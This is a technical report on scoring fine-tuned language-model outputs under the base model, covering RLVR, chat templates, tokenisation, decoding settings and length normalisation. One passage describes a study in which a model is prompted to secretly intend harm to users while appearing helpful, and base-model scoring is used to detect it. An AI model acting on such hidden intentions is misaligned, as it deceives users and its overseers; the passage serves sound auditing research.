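# Scoring fine-tuned model outputs by their log-likelihood under the base model

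## What the test measures and what it is meant to decide

The test compares a language model before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates responses to a set of prompts, and researchers compute each response's log-likelihood under the base model. They use these scores to investigate whether fine-tuning changed what the model can produce or only how often it produces certain responses.

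A language model takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of books, web pages, code and conversation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. Studies of fine-tuning often use the term more loosely, for whichever checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the fine-tuning started from, even if it had already had some training after pretraining.

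The tuned model is the base model after fine-tuning. It may have learned from demonstrations, from human preferences between answers, or from answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or code with unit tests. In the last kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes the right ones more probable.

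### Selection or addition

A tuned model usually beats its base model on the first attempt. Fine-tuning could have raised the probability of good answers the base model could already write, or it could have enabled the model to write answers the base model would practically never have produced.

Much of the evidence comes from repeated sampling, usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scored higher than their base models at k = 1 but lower once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. They concluded that RLVR makes existing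 solutions easier to sample but either leaves the range of problems the model can solve unchanged or narrows it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did widen that range in their experiments.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion. It isolates 29 grade-school math problems that the tuned model got right but a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. Given 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. The paper also reports that much longer training raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, and acknowledges that sustained training can add modest reasoning ability.

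If reinforcement learning merely sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should work as well. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which it did. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results. Sharpening improved three base models' scores by 2.35 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, a benchmark of moderate difficulty, but gave no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a hard American competition. Yet forcing one base model to begin its AIME answers with "Alright", the tuned model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Sharpening favours outputs that were already probable, while a reward favours correct ones, so reinforcement learning could still work by selection even where sharpening fails. The opening-word result is better evidence for selection, because the base model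 wrote the rest of each answer itself.

By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that training on search tasks produced an agent whose best result in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in sixteen, and concludes that training expanded the model's abilities. Sixteen is a small number of attempts, though, and how much that matters depends on what counts as an ability the starting model has.

Counting successes requires many samples and works only where a checker can mark the answer. Likelihood scoring avoids both problems because the base model can score any text in a single pass, including refusals and advice.

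### Why the answer matters for safety training

If safety training selects behaviour the base model already had, researchers can sample that behaviour from the base model, look for its internal representation there and trace it to the pretraining data. If fine-tuning added the behaviour, they have to get their evidence from the tuned model, because the base model contains nothing to examine.

Marks and his co-authors lean towards selection, the view that a base model learns to simulate many characters and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Some support comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which found that directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to character traits were present within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and remained largely effective for steering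 the model after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models exposed to favourable writing about AI during pretraining stayed better aligned than baselines after identical post-training.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) provides a more direct demonstration using likelihood scoring. Amram gave a tuned model hidden instructions saying that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpfully, then filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. The base model scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The difference between the two scores, summed over 30 answers, separated the secretly harmful source from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). When asked to tell the two sources apart,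 the tuned model reached only 0.36 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.48.

This result is striking for auditing but has limited bearing on the dispute. The hidden intention came from a prompt rather than fine-tuning, and the auditor must already have a hypothesis to put in the description. The same method performed at chance (0.52) when the outputs were number sequences and it had to distinguish a harmful secret intention from a friendly one.

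Some evidence also suggests that a disposition may originate in pretraining but barely show until fine-tuning, so the base model can be a poor place to look for it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared a recipe meant to instil an aligned persona from the start of pretraining with an ordinary one. At the end of pretraining, the two base models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on a test of agreement with a written constitution, a difference well within noise. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training.

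### The quantities

In this report, x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the n tokens of a response y. Logarithms are natural, so log-likelihoods are in nats.

- The chain rule factorises a response's probability: P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).
- Total log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product, or equally the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.
- Perplexity is exp(−total log-likelihood / n), and a lower value means a better-predicted response.
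- Entropy is the average of −log P(y | x) over responses that the model itself samples.
- The log-ratio of a response is log P_tuned(y | x) − log P_base(y | x), and single tokens have log-ratios too.
- KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the tuned model's own responses.

Suppose a tuned model answers a prompt with four tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.036. The four logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −2.30 and −0.11, which sum to −3.32 nats. Dividing by four, changing the sign and exponentiating gives a perplexity of 2.30, equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely options at every token. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of the total log-likelihood. If the tuned model gave that token a probability of 0.8 and gave the other tokens the same probabilities as the base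 model, the log-ratio of the response's tuned probability to its base probability would be log 8, or about 2.08 nats.

In a long sample from a model, the average of −log P per token is nearly always close to the model's entropy per token, called its entropy rate. The responses for which this holds form the typical set, which often excludes the single most probable response.

### Why inclusion needs a threshold and a budget

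Checking whether the tuned model's responses lie within the base model's support, meaning the set of responses with probability above zero, is uninformative because the answer is always yes. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them, and an exponential is never zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability. These responses make up the nominal support. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about sampling, which is that if the number of samples, k, is astronomically large, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

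Decoding settings such as top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. The experimenter can switch these settings off, so the zeros don't show what the model learned.

A threshold on the probability of the exact text does not work either, because most long responses are too improbable to ever be sampled again, including those the base model wrote itself. The base model would write the four-token response above about once in 28 samples, but a 400-token response with the same perplexity has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁴⁴.

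The October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?* adds up the probability of all correct responses to a question. Let s(x) be the probability that one response to question x passes the verifier, under stated decoding settings. The question is accessible to the model at resolution ε if s(x) > ε. The same idea extends to behaviours that no verifier can check, provided someone defines what counts as an instance. A model's effective support is everything whose probability exceeds ε, and inclusion is the claim that the tuned model's behaviours lie within the base model's effective support.

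The threshold must also match the sampling budget. With k independent samples, each with success probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If s is 0.001, that chance is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 8,192. After 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper bound on s is about 0.00037, according to Wu and colleagues. After sixteen failures, the same formula gives 0.17, so a starting model that fails a single question sixteen times could still have a success rate of about one in six on that question.

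Whether the starting model "could already do" one set of graph-colouring puzzles in their data depends on how many samples it is allowed per puzzle. That model, itself a distilled checkpoint, solved 4.4% of the puzzles within 16 samples each, 40.6% within 1,024 and 90.1% within 4,096. After RLVR training, the model solved 88.1% on the first attempt.

Wu and colleagues also describe pure selection as an idealised update in which training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, leaving the proportions among those responses unchanged. If the correct responses had a combined probability of 0.0001 before training and 0.5 after, the factor would be 5,000. The base model could already produce each of these responses but would almost always fail the question, whereas the trained model would answer it correctly half the time. An update can therefore be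 selection in the nominal sense and expansion in the effective sense, and some of the disagreement in the literature is about which sense to use.

### The test in five steps

1. Sample the tuned model. The experimenter draws several responses to each prompt and records the decoding settings. Yue and colleagues drew 16 responses per problem, and *SAGE* (2026), a study of exploration in RLVR, drew 64.

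2. Rebuild the context. A chat model sees each message inside a chat template, the markers and role labels that separate the user's words from the assistant's. A base model may never have met those markers, so the experimenter must decide what text comes before the response. Amram used a plain transcript with a short description of the assistant at the top.

3. Score the response under the base model. The base model reads the context and the response together and gives a probability to each response token in turn, always with the tuned model's actual earlier tokens as context. This is teacher forcing. The base model generates nothing, and only the response tokens count towards the score. The result, usually reported per token, is the base-scored perplexity.

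4. Compare with a reference sample. A perplexity of 2.30 is neither high nor low on its own. The usual yardstick is a set of responses that the base model wrote to the same prompts, scored in the same way.

5. Draw the inference. Yue and colleagues took low base-scored perplexity as a sign that the base model already contained the tuned model's reasoning. *SAGE* states the converse hypothesis, that newly discovered ways of reasoning appear as high-perplexity outliers, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues from high scores to capabilities beyond the base model.

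The first four steps are measurement. The fifth infers the probability of a behaviour from the probability of particular texts, and that inference needs a separate argument.

### Base-scored and self-scored perplexity

"Perplexity" can refer to two different measurements, because a response can be scored under the base model or under the model that wrote it. In *AMIR-GRPO*, Yari and Koto (2026) examine whether reasoning learned by reinforcement is novel, but they score each response under the model that wrote it. They compared GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, with their own variant, drawing 16 responses from each tuned model on six competition problems. The GRPO model's perplexities fell in a narrow band. The variant's spread more widely, with a longer tail of responses that were improbable even under the model that produced them.

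Yari and Koto read the narrow band as a sign that GRPO had concentrated the model on a few kinds of solution. That is a reasonable use of self-scored perplexity, but the measure does not show where those solutions came from. If a tuned model gave every prompt the same bizarre sentence with certainty, its self-scored perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value, however improbable the sentence was under the base model. The paper bases its case for new solutions on a separate count of which problems each model solved.

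Averaged over the tuned model's own responses, the negative log-likelihood under the base model equals the tuned model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. Scoring those responses under the tuned model instead gives the entropy without the divergence, which is the only term that depends on the base model.

Even as a measure of concentration, self-scoring is limited because it works at the level of tokens. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of token choices and of final answers before and after RLVR. In one pair of models, the tuned model was less predictable than the base model in its wording (average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52) but more predictable in its final answers (entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66).

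## Choosing the base checkpoint, the prompt and the chat template

To score a response under the base model, the experimenter has to choose a checkpoint, the text that comes before the response, and the settings for sampling and tokenising the response. Any of these choices can change the score for reasons unrelated to what the fine-tuned model learned in fine-tuning.

### Which checkpoint counts as the base

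The base model is usually the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from, so that any difference between the two models comes from the fine-tuning under study. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics models that started from purely pretrained ones, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The coding models they tested started from either an instruction-tuned model or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had been trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Open-source coding work conventionally starts from such models because reinforcement learning on a purely pretrained model tends to be unstable and less effective.

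ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so its perplexity results describe how far RLVR moved a model that had already been trained on reasoning traces. If ProRL's responses are probable under that starting model, RLVR may have added little to what the model learned from distillation, but this isn't evidence that the reasoning came from pretraining. It would also be a mistake to score the responses under the original pretrained model and credit RLVR with the whole difference, because part of it is due to distillation.

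Where both checkpoints are available, the experimenter can score each response under both and separate the two stages, because log-ratios add up:

log P_tuned − log P_pretrained = (log P_tuned − log P_start) + (log P_start − log P_pretrained)

In a hypothetical example, a 1,000-token response has a total log-likelihood of −300 nats under the tuned model, −350 under the distilled starting model and −800 under the pretrained model. Of the 500 nats between the pretrained and tuned models, distillation accounts for 450 and RLVR for 50. A study would therefore report a change of only 50 nats if it used the distilled model as the base, but 500 if it used the pretrained model.

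### What a chat template adds

To prompt a base model, the user only has to supply text for it to continue, but a chat model needs more structure. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a chat template, which is a small piece of code stored with the tokenizer, turns a list of messages into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. OpenAI introduced one widely copied format, ChatML, as an early attempt at a standard. *DUET* (2026), a study of RLVR, gives the exact templates for Qwen3 base models, which use ChatML, and for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model. Both templates are described in words below.

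| Position | ChatML (Qwen3 base) | Llama 3 format |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | Nothing | A marker for the beginning of the text |
| Before the user's message | A marker that opens a message, then the word "user" | A marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header |
| After the user's message | A marker that closes the message | A marker that ends the turn |
| Before the answer | The opening marker again, then the word "assistant" | A header containing the word "assistant" |

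Some templates also insert text that the user never wrote. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces several examples. The Qwen2.5 template begins with the model's name, its maker and a statement that it is a helpful assistant. The Llama 3.1 template includes a knowledge cutoff and a current date, and the Qwen3 template puts an empty pair of thinking markers before the answer. An experimenter who applies such a template to the base model scores the response given the inserted text as well, and the words "helpful assistant" could easily affect the probability of a refusal.

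Another problem is that a base model can't learn what a chat-template marker means if the marker never appears in its training data. Models represent each token by a vector of learned numbers called an embedding, and some keep separate embeddings for input and output. In those models, according to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), an unseen token's input embedding either stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Its output embedding does change, because every training step lowers the probability of tokens that are never the right answer. A base model can therefore get almost no information from a role marker in its prompt and give almost no probability to an end-of-turn marker in the response.

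Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to pick out the 2% of each model's tokens that looked most under-trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 tokens tested met this criterion, and across models such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Most of their examples are fragments of usernames, code and foreign words. They largely excluded special tokens, since developers often include untrained ones on purpose so that later fine-tuning can use them without changing the tokenizer.

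Evidence about role markers comes from people who have trained them. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, imone reports in *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* that the base model's weights for the end-of-turn marker and both header markers are zero. If their input embeddings are all zero, the model can distinguish the three markers only by their positions in the text. In a 2024 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Daniel Han of the fine-tuning library Unsloth warned that applying the Llama 3 instruct template to the base model can make fine-tuning fail numerically.

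Both imone and Han repair the model by replacing the empty embeddings with an average of others. This helps with training, but it doesn't make the markers meaningful to a base model used only for scoring. The repaired copy and the released checkpoint can also give different scores under the same template.

Other developers leave the markers at random values. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models' markers for assistant turns, reasoning and tool calls kept their random initial embeddings until mid-training, a stage of more selective training after the main pretraining run. The smaller model then learned them without trouble. In the larger one, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilised training, so the developers started each marker from the average of its component word pieces and gave it a 100-step warm-up. In a Laguna checkpoint saved before mid-training,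 the chat template would surround the question with markers the model had not learned, which would act as noise.

A base model may also have learned role markers from text that isn't chat. Land and Bartolo found that some special tokens they expected to be untrained had apparently appeared in the training data, probably because code repositories and guides to language models print them as ordinary text. A base model trained on role markers only in such text might predict that a chat prompt continues as a programming tutorial.

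### Base models that have seen conversations

Many recent base models were trained on questions with answers, and some handle a chat template well. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its chat template, but Google's Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given its own template. Kissane and colleagues got usable answers from Gemma after changing the role name from "model" to "assistant" and adding colons, small edits that are easy to overlook in a description of methods.

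Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of templates more systematically in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often inside a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models answered most often when given the bare question, at a rate of 100%. Liu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, taking the most probable token at each step. The average scores varied widely with the prompt.

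| Text before the response | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The template used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The last template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in ordinary English and asks for the reasoning and the answer inside tags. Untrained role markers cannot fully explain its poor results, because it writes the roles in plain text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the models on questions directly followed by answers, which would make the bare question the format closest to the training data. This is a hypothesis about undisclosed data, but it fits Alibaba's statement that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model.

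The table gives accuracies, not likelihoods, but it shows how much a template can change what a base model writes. Liu and colleagues also report that a mismatched template can destroy reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. If an experimenter uses that template for both models, some of the measured change is the recovery of this ability. The same responses might look much closer to what the base model would have written if they were scored after the question alone, without the template.

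In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) replicated a method that improves a frozen model's accuracy by choosing which layers to skip or repeat for each question, and found a similar confusion between format and ability. With the original prompts, the gain came from repairing the format of the answers. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the method's first choice was always the standard model. The study involved no fine-tuning, but a tuned model can also gain accuracy by learning to present answers in the form that a checker expects.

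Where developers disclose their data, the experimenter can check what a base model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, lists every source in the base model's 100 billion tokens of mid-training data. About 8.3 billion tokens are reasoning traces and related synthetic data, some of it from models such as QwQ and Gemini, and another 6.1 billion are instructions with responses. For one of the instruction sets, the developers compared formats and chose to join the messages with blank lines instead of chat markers. Olmo 3's base model was therefore trained on many assistant-style answers, and blank lines are a more natural context for scoring them than a chat template.

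For such a model, a high likelihood for a chat answer or a chain of reasoning may reflect data that the developers added to prepare it for fine-tuning. Testing whether ordinary web text was enough to produce the behaviour requires a checkpoint from before mid-training, or an older model. Kissane and colleagues used LLaMA 1 7B because its web data predates the release of ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests they gave it, though more bluntly than the chat model derived from it.

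### Ways to set the context, and their costs

No context is neutral, so the aim is a context that the base model can process but that doesn't reveal too much of the answer. Before scoring, it helps to sample a few dozen responses from the base model under each candidate context and read them. If they repeat the question or drift into unrelated text, a low score for the tuned model's answer under that context is weak evidence about the answer itself.

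The experimenter can frame the prompt in plain text, labelling the request and the response with ordinary words such as "Question" and "Answer" or "User" and "Assistant". This avoids markers the base model wasn't trained on, but the choice of words can affect its predictions. In the discussion under the post by Kissane and colleagues, one commenter suggested that a base model would predict far less scrupulous responses from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Describing the assistant as helpful or polite goes further, supplying part of the character that fine-tuning is supposed to have selected or created, so Kissane and colleagues removed the usual description when they tested LLaMA 1.

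**Worked examples.** A few sample questions and answers in the prompt show the base model the expected format. They also make responses in a similar style more probable, so examples from the tuned model will raise the scores of its other responses. Examples written by people or by the base model reduce this problem. Yue and colleagues left examples out to avoid influencing the base model's reasoning, and accepted that it would often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Examples don't always help, since both Qwen2.5-Math models did worse with four of them than with the question alone.

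**The same template for both models.** This keeps the context fixed, so the log-ratio reflects only the change in weights. It is the natural choice for RLVR runs in which the base model used that template from the first training step, as the Qwen3 base models did in *DUET*. The cost is that the base model may read the template badly. If the experimenter instead scores the base model in a plain frame and the tuned model in its chat template, the log-ratio includes the effect of changing the context. Scoring the base model both ways shows how large that effect is:

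log P_tuned(chat) − log P_base(plain) = [log P_tuned(chat) − log P_base(chat)] + [log P_base(chat) − log P_base(plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of the change in weights under the chat template, and the second is how much the change of context raises or lowers the base model's log-likelihood.

**Leaving markers out of the score.** The score already excludes the prompt's markers, but the response usually ends with a marker too, and one that the base model hasn't learned to predict can badly distort the score. Land and Bartolo found that AI21's Jamba model never gave one start-of-text marker a probability above roughly 10⁻⁸, even though the marker had clearly appeared in the training data. Presumably the model had only seen it as input. Short responses, such as brief refusals, are affected most. If a base model gave an end-of-turn marker a probability of 10⁻⁸, counting that marker would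 raise the perplexity of a 12-token answer from 2.3 to 8.9, but that of a 500-token answer only from 2.3 to 2.4.

Leaving out the final marker discards information about when the model stops, which is one of the more visible differences between a chat model and a base model. The experimenter can report the marker's log-probability separately. Markers in the middle of a response, such as those that close a section of reasoning, are harder to handle because they stay in the context and can lower the scores of later tokens, even if their own log-probabilities are dropped from the sum. Replacing them with ordinary words avoids this, but the scored text then differs slightly from the model's output.

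The result always depends on the context, so researchers should report scores under several contexts and give the exact text of each. A reasonable minimum is the bare request, a plain dialogue frame that doesn't describe the assistant, and the tuned model's own template. If a conclusion holds under all three, it probably isn't due to the choice of context.

### A refusal under three contexts

A chat model might reply to a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The request alone gives the base model little evidence that a reply will follow. The next words could be another sentence from the same writer, a list of similar questions or the rest of a web page. Labels for a user and an assistant make a reply much more likely, and a description of the assistant as helpful and polite narrows down what kind of reply it will be.

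This effect can be large. In a comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a co-author reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests under plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. When he opened the prompt with a sentence describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, the same model refused 100%. Many of these were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand or not to know how, so the 100% figure overstates how often it objected to the harm.

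These rates cover refusals of any wording. The probabilities below are for the one sentence and are invented to show how the calculation works, assuming the tokenizer splits the sentence into 12 tokens.

| Part of the sentence | Bare request | Dialogue frame | Frame with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" (3 tokens) | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| ", but I can't" (5 tokens) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
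| "help with that." (4 tokens) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000000001 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |
| Total log-likelihood (nats) | −20.7 | −9.9 | −3.5 |
| Perplexity | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The base model would produce this exact sentence about once in a billion samples after the bare request, once in 20,000 in the dialogue frame and once in 33 with the description. The sentence's log-likelihood differs by 10.8 nats between the first two contexts, and 6.9 of those nats come from the words "I'm sorry". The remaining words add less to the difference because "I'm sorry" already indicates that someone is replying and declining.

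If the tuned model gives the sentence a probability of 0.6 in its own template, its log-ratio to the base model is 20.2 nats when the base model's context is the bare request, 9.4 nats with the dialogue frame and 3.0 nats with the description. A researcher who reported only the first figure might conclude that safety training created the refusal, while one who reported only the last might conclude that it was barely needed. The bare request is the right context for measuring how the base model continues a user's raw text. The dialogue frame is better for testing whether the base model already associates assistants with refusing. The description is useful for finding out how little prompting it takes to bring the refusal out, but the refusal's probability is then partly due to the prompt.

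### Tokenisation and truncated responses

The two models must also split text the same way. After releasing OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models, its developers discovered that the base and instruction-tuned versions split text by different rules before tokenisation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they retrained the instruction-tuned models to match. An experimenter can catch such a mismatch by running both tokenisers on the same responses and comparing the token IDs.

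Even with identical tokenizers, the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer splits a given word in one standard way, but a model generating one token at a time can produce the same word in smaller pieces. If the experimenter saves only the text and tokenizes it again, the base model may score a different sequence from the one the tuned model sampled. Keeping the original tokens prevents this, but an unusual split may lower the response's score. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that a small Llama base model learned to handle unusual splits when it was fine-tuned on instructions in a dialogue template. Its spelling score was 0.786 when trained with the template and 0.07 without it. A tuned model may therefore continue fluently after a split that its base model handles poorly. Scoring each response with both the original and the re-tokenized sequence shows whether this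 matters in practice.

A stray space at the end of the prompt can make the response's first token look improbable even when the words are ordinary. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Assistant:" followed by " I" gives different tokens from "Assistant: " followed by "I". The safest approach is to put the space at the start of the response, tokenize the prompt and response together, and check where the boundary falls.

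Length limits create another mismatch. Yue and colleagues stopped generation at 16,384 tokens, while Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 in their template comparison. A response cut off at the limit can still be scored, as the probability that a response begins that way, but it has no ending and may have no answer. Some cut-off responses are repetitive loops, which can have very low perplexity without any useful reasoning because repetition is easy to predict. Base models tend to continue after answering and may invent the user's next question, so the experimenter needs a rule for where the response ends. Studies should apply the same length limit to both models, report how many responses hit it, and give results with and without those responses.

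### Decoding settings

Researchers often sample with settings that favour probable tokens, then score with the model's unmodified probabilities. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled from both base and tuned models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes probable tokens more probable when T is below 1. Top-p then keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches the chosen level.

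If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then removes the third token, because the first two add up to more than 0.95, and leaves probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. Samples drawn without these settings have a perplexity of 2.45 under the original probabilities, and samples drawn with them have a perplexity of 1.97. The perplexity is a fifth lower even though the same model, with no extra training, generated and scored both sets of samples.

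If a study samples the tuned model at temperature 0.6 and the base model at 1, the lower temperature alone can make the tuned responses look typical of the base model, or even more probable than the base model's own samples. Using the same settings for both models, as Yue and colleagues did, removes the most obvious bias. The settings may still shift the two models' scores by different amounts, because lowering the temperature has less effect on a tuned model that is already nearly certain of each token. The identity relating base-scored likelihood, entropy and KL divergence applies to the tuned model's unmodified distribution, so samples drawn at 0.6 with top-p do not estimate that distribution's KL divergence from the base model.

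Scoring with the modified settings as well doesn't always work, because a single token that top-p rules out makes a response's perplexity infinite. The cleanest design is to sample both models at temperature 1 without top-p and score the responses at temperature 1. To study the tuned model as people use it, the experimenter can also sample responses with the deployed settings and report those results separately.

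## Turning token scores into one number when responses differ in length

The base model gives each token in a response a log-probability, and most studies reduce these to one number per response, usually the perplexity. The choice of summary matters most when the tuned model writes much longer responses than the base model, as models trained to reason often do.

### Why long responses have low totals

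No token has a probability above 1, so adding a token can never raise the total log-likelihood. If a response averages h nats of negative log-probability per token, its total log-likelihood is −h times its length in tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that *War and Peace* will inevitably have a much smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*.

Reasoning traces are long enough for this effect to dominate the total score. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems from a small reasoning model, and they averaged 3,761 tokens. If a base model gave every token of such a solution a probability of 0.9, the total would be −396 nats, a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷². A 50-token answer would score far higher, at −35 nats or about 10⁻¹⁵, even if the model gave each token a probability of only 0.5.

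The usual fix is to divide the total log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as perplexity does. The score then measures how predictable the average token is rather than how probable the whole response is. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) similarly notes that a translation system that divides by length is in effect searching for the sentence with the highest average log-probability per word.

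The base model's entropy rate is a natural benchmark for the mean, but very different responses can have the same mean.

### Dilution and padding

**Dilution.** Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a response a probability of 0.9 each and one token a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.126, barely above the 1.111 it would be without the rare token. A response of the same length with a probability of about 0.888 for every token would have the same perplexity and the same total log-likelihood, so you can't tell from either figure whether a response contains one nearly impossible token or slightly unusual wording throughout.

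**Padding.** Suppose a response has 200 tokens that average 0.7 nats of negative log-probability, for a perplexity of 2.01. The model then adds 200 tokens copied from earlier text, which average only 0.01 nats. The total log-probability falls from −140 to −142 nats, so the longer response is about seven times less probable, but its perplexity drops to 1.43. Extra text lowers the perplexity whenever it is more predictable on average than the text before it.

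Real text behaves the same way. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that duplicating one sentence cut its perplexity from 140.1 to 17.0. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), adding a long string of nonsense words before a short sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. In short texts, by contrast, each token has a large effect on the average. In the first paper, removing the final punctuation mark from one sentence nearly doubled its perplexity, from 952.6 to 1,870.9.

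Reasoning traces often contain this kind of padding because models repeat their intermediate results. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tracks the last digit of the answer 177 through one response. Its probability was 16.0% in the original calculation, 90.4% in a verification step and 99.99% in the final answer. A mistake also becomes more probable when it is repeated. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first "3" had a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%.

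Just and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models to score solutions that other models had written. Their goal was to choose training data for smaller models, but the set-up resembles base-model scoring. They compared each token's log-probability given all the earlier text with its log-probability given only the prompt and nearby text. The benefit of the full context grew by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 nats per token from the beginning of a response to the end. A long response can therefore have a lower perplexity partly because the model has more context when it predicts the later tokens, so dividing by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

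The mean also ranked the sources of training data badly. Solutions from Qwen3-32B had the highest mean log-probability of three sources, but models trained on them were the least accurate. But among solutions from a single source, those with higher means made better training data. This suggests that the mean is more informative when responses are similar in style and length, and responses from a base model and a model trained to reason often are not.

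### When the tuned model restates the question

A commenter in an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper questioned its inference from low perplexity under the base model, because copying could also lower perplexity. If a reasoning model tends to repeat parts of the question word for word, those parts will have a perplexity close to 1 and would bring down the average for the whole response, even if the important steps had very low probability under the base model. Using more words to say the same thing would have a similar effect.

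Restating the question is common. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect restatements at the start of reasoning traces. It found them in 71% to 86% of traces from three open reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one 8-billion-parameter model, removing the restatement shortened a trace by about 219 tokens on average.

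The most direct check is to recalculate the mean without copied spans for both the tuned and base models' responses. The experimenter could mark every run of, say, eight or more tokens that has already appeared in the prompt or response, then drop those tokens from both the sum and the token count. If the tuned model's responses still have lower perplexity, this kind of copying does not explain the result. If the difference disappears, the original scores can't support the inference.

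The copied text should stay in the context while the base model scores the rest, because deleting it also changes the scores of the remaining tokens. When Hao and colleagues deleted restatements, the remaining reasoning became less predictable by 1.14 nats per token in traces with correct answers and 1.29 in traces with wrong ones. The model that wrote the traces also scored them, so the figures for a base model could be quite different.

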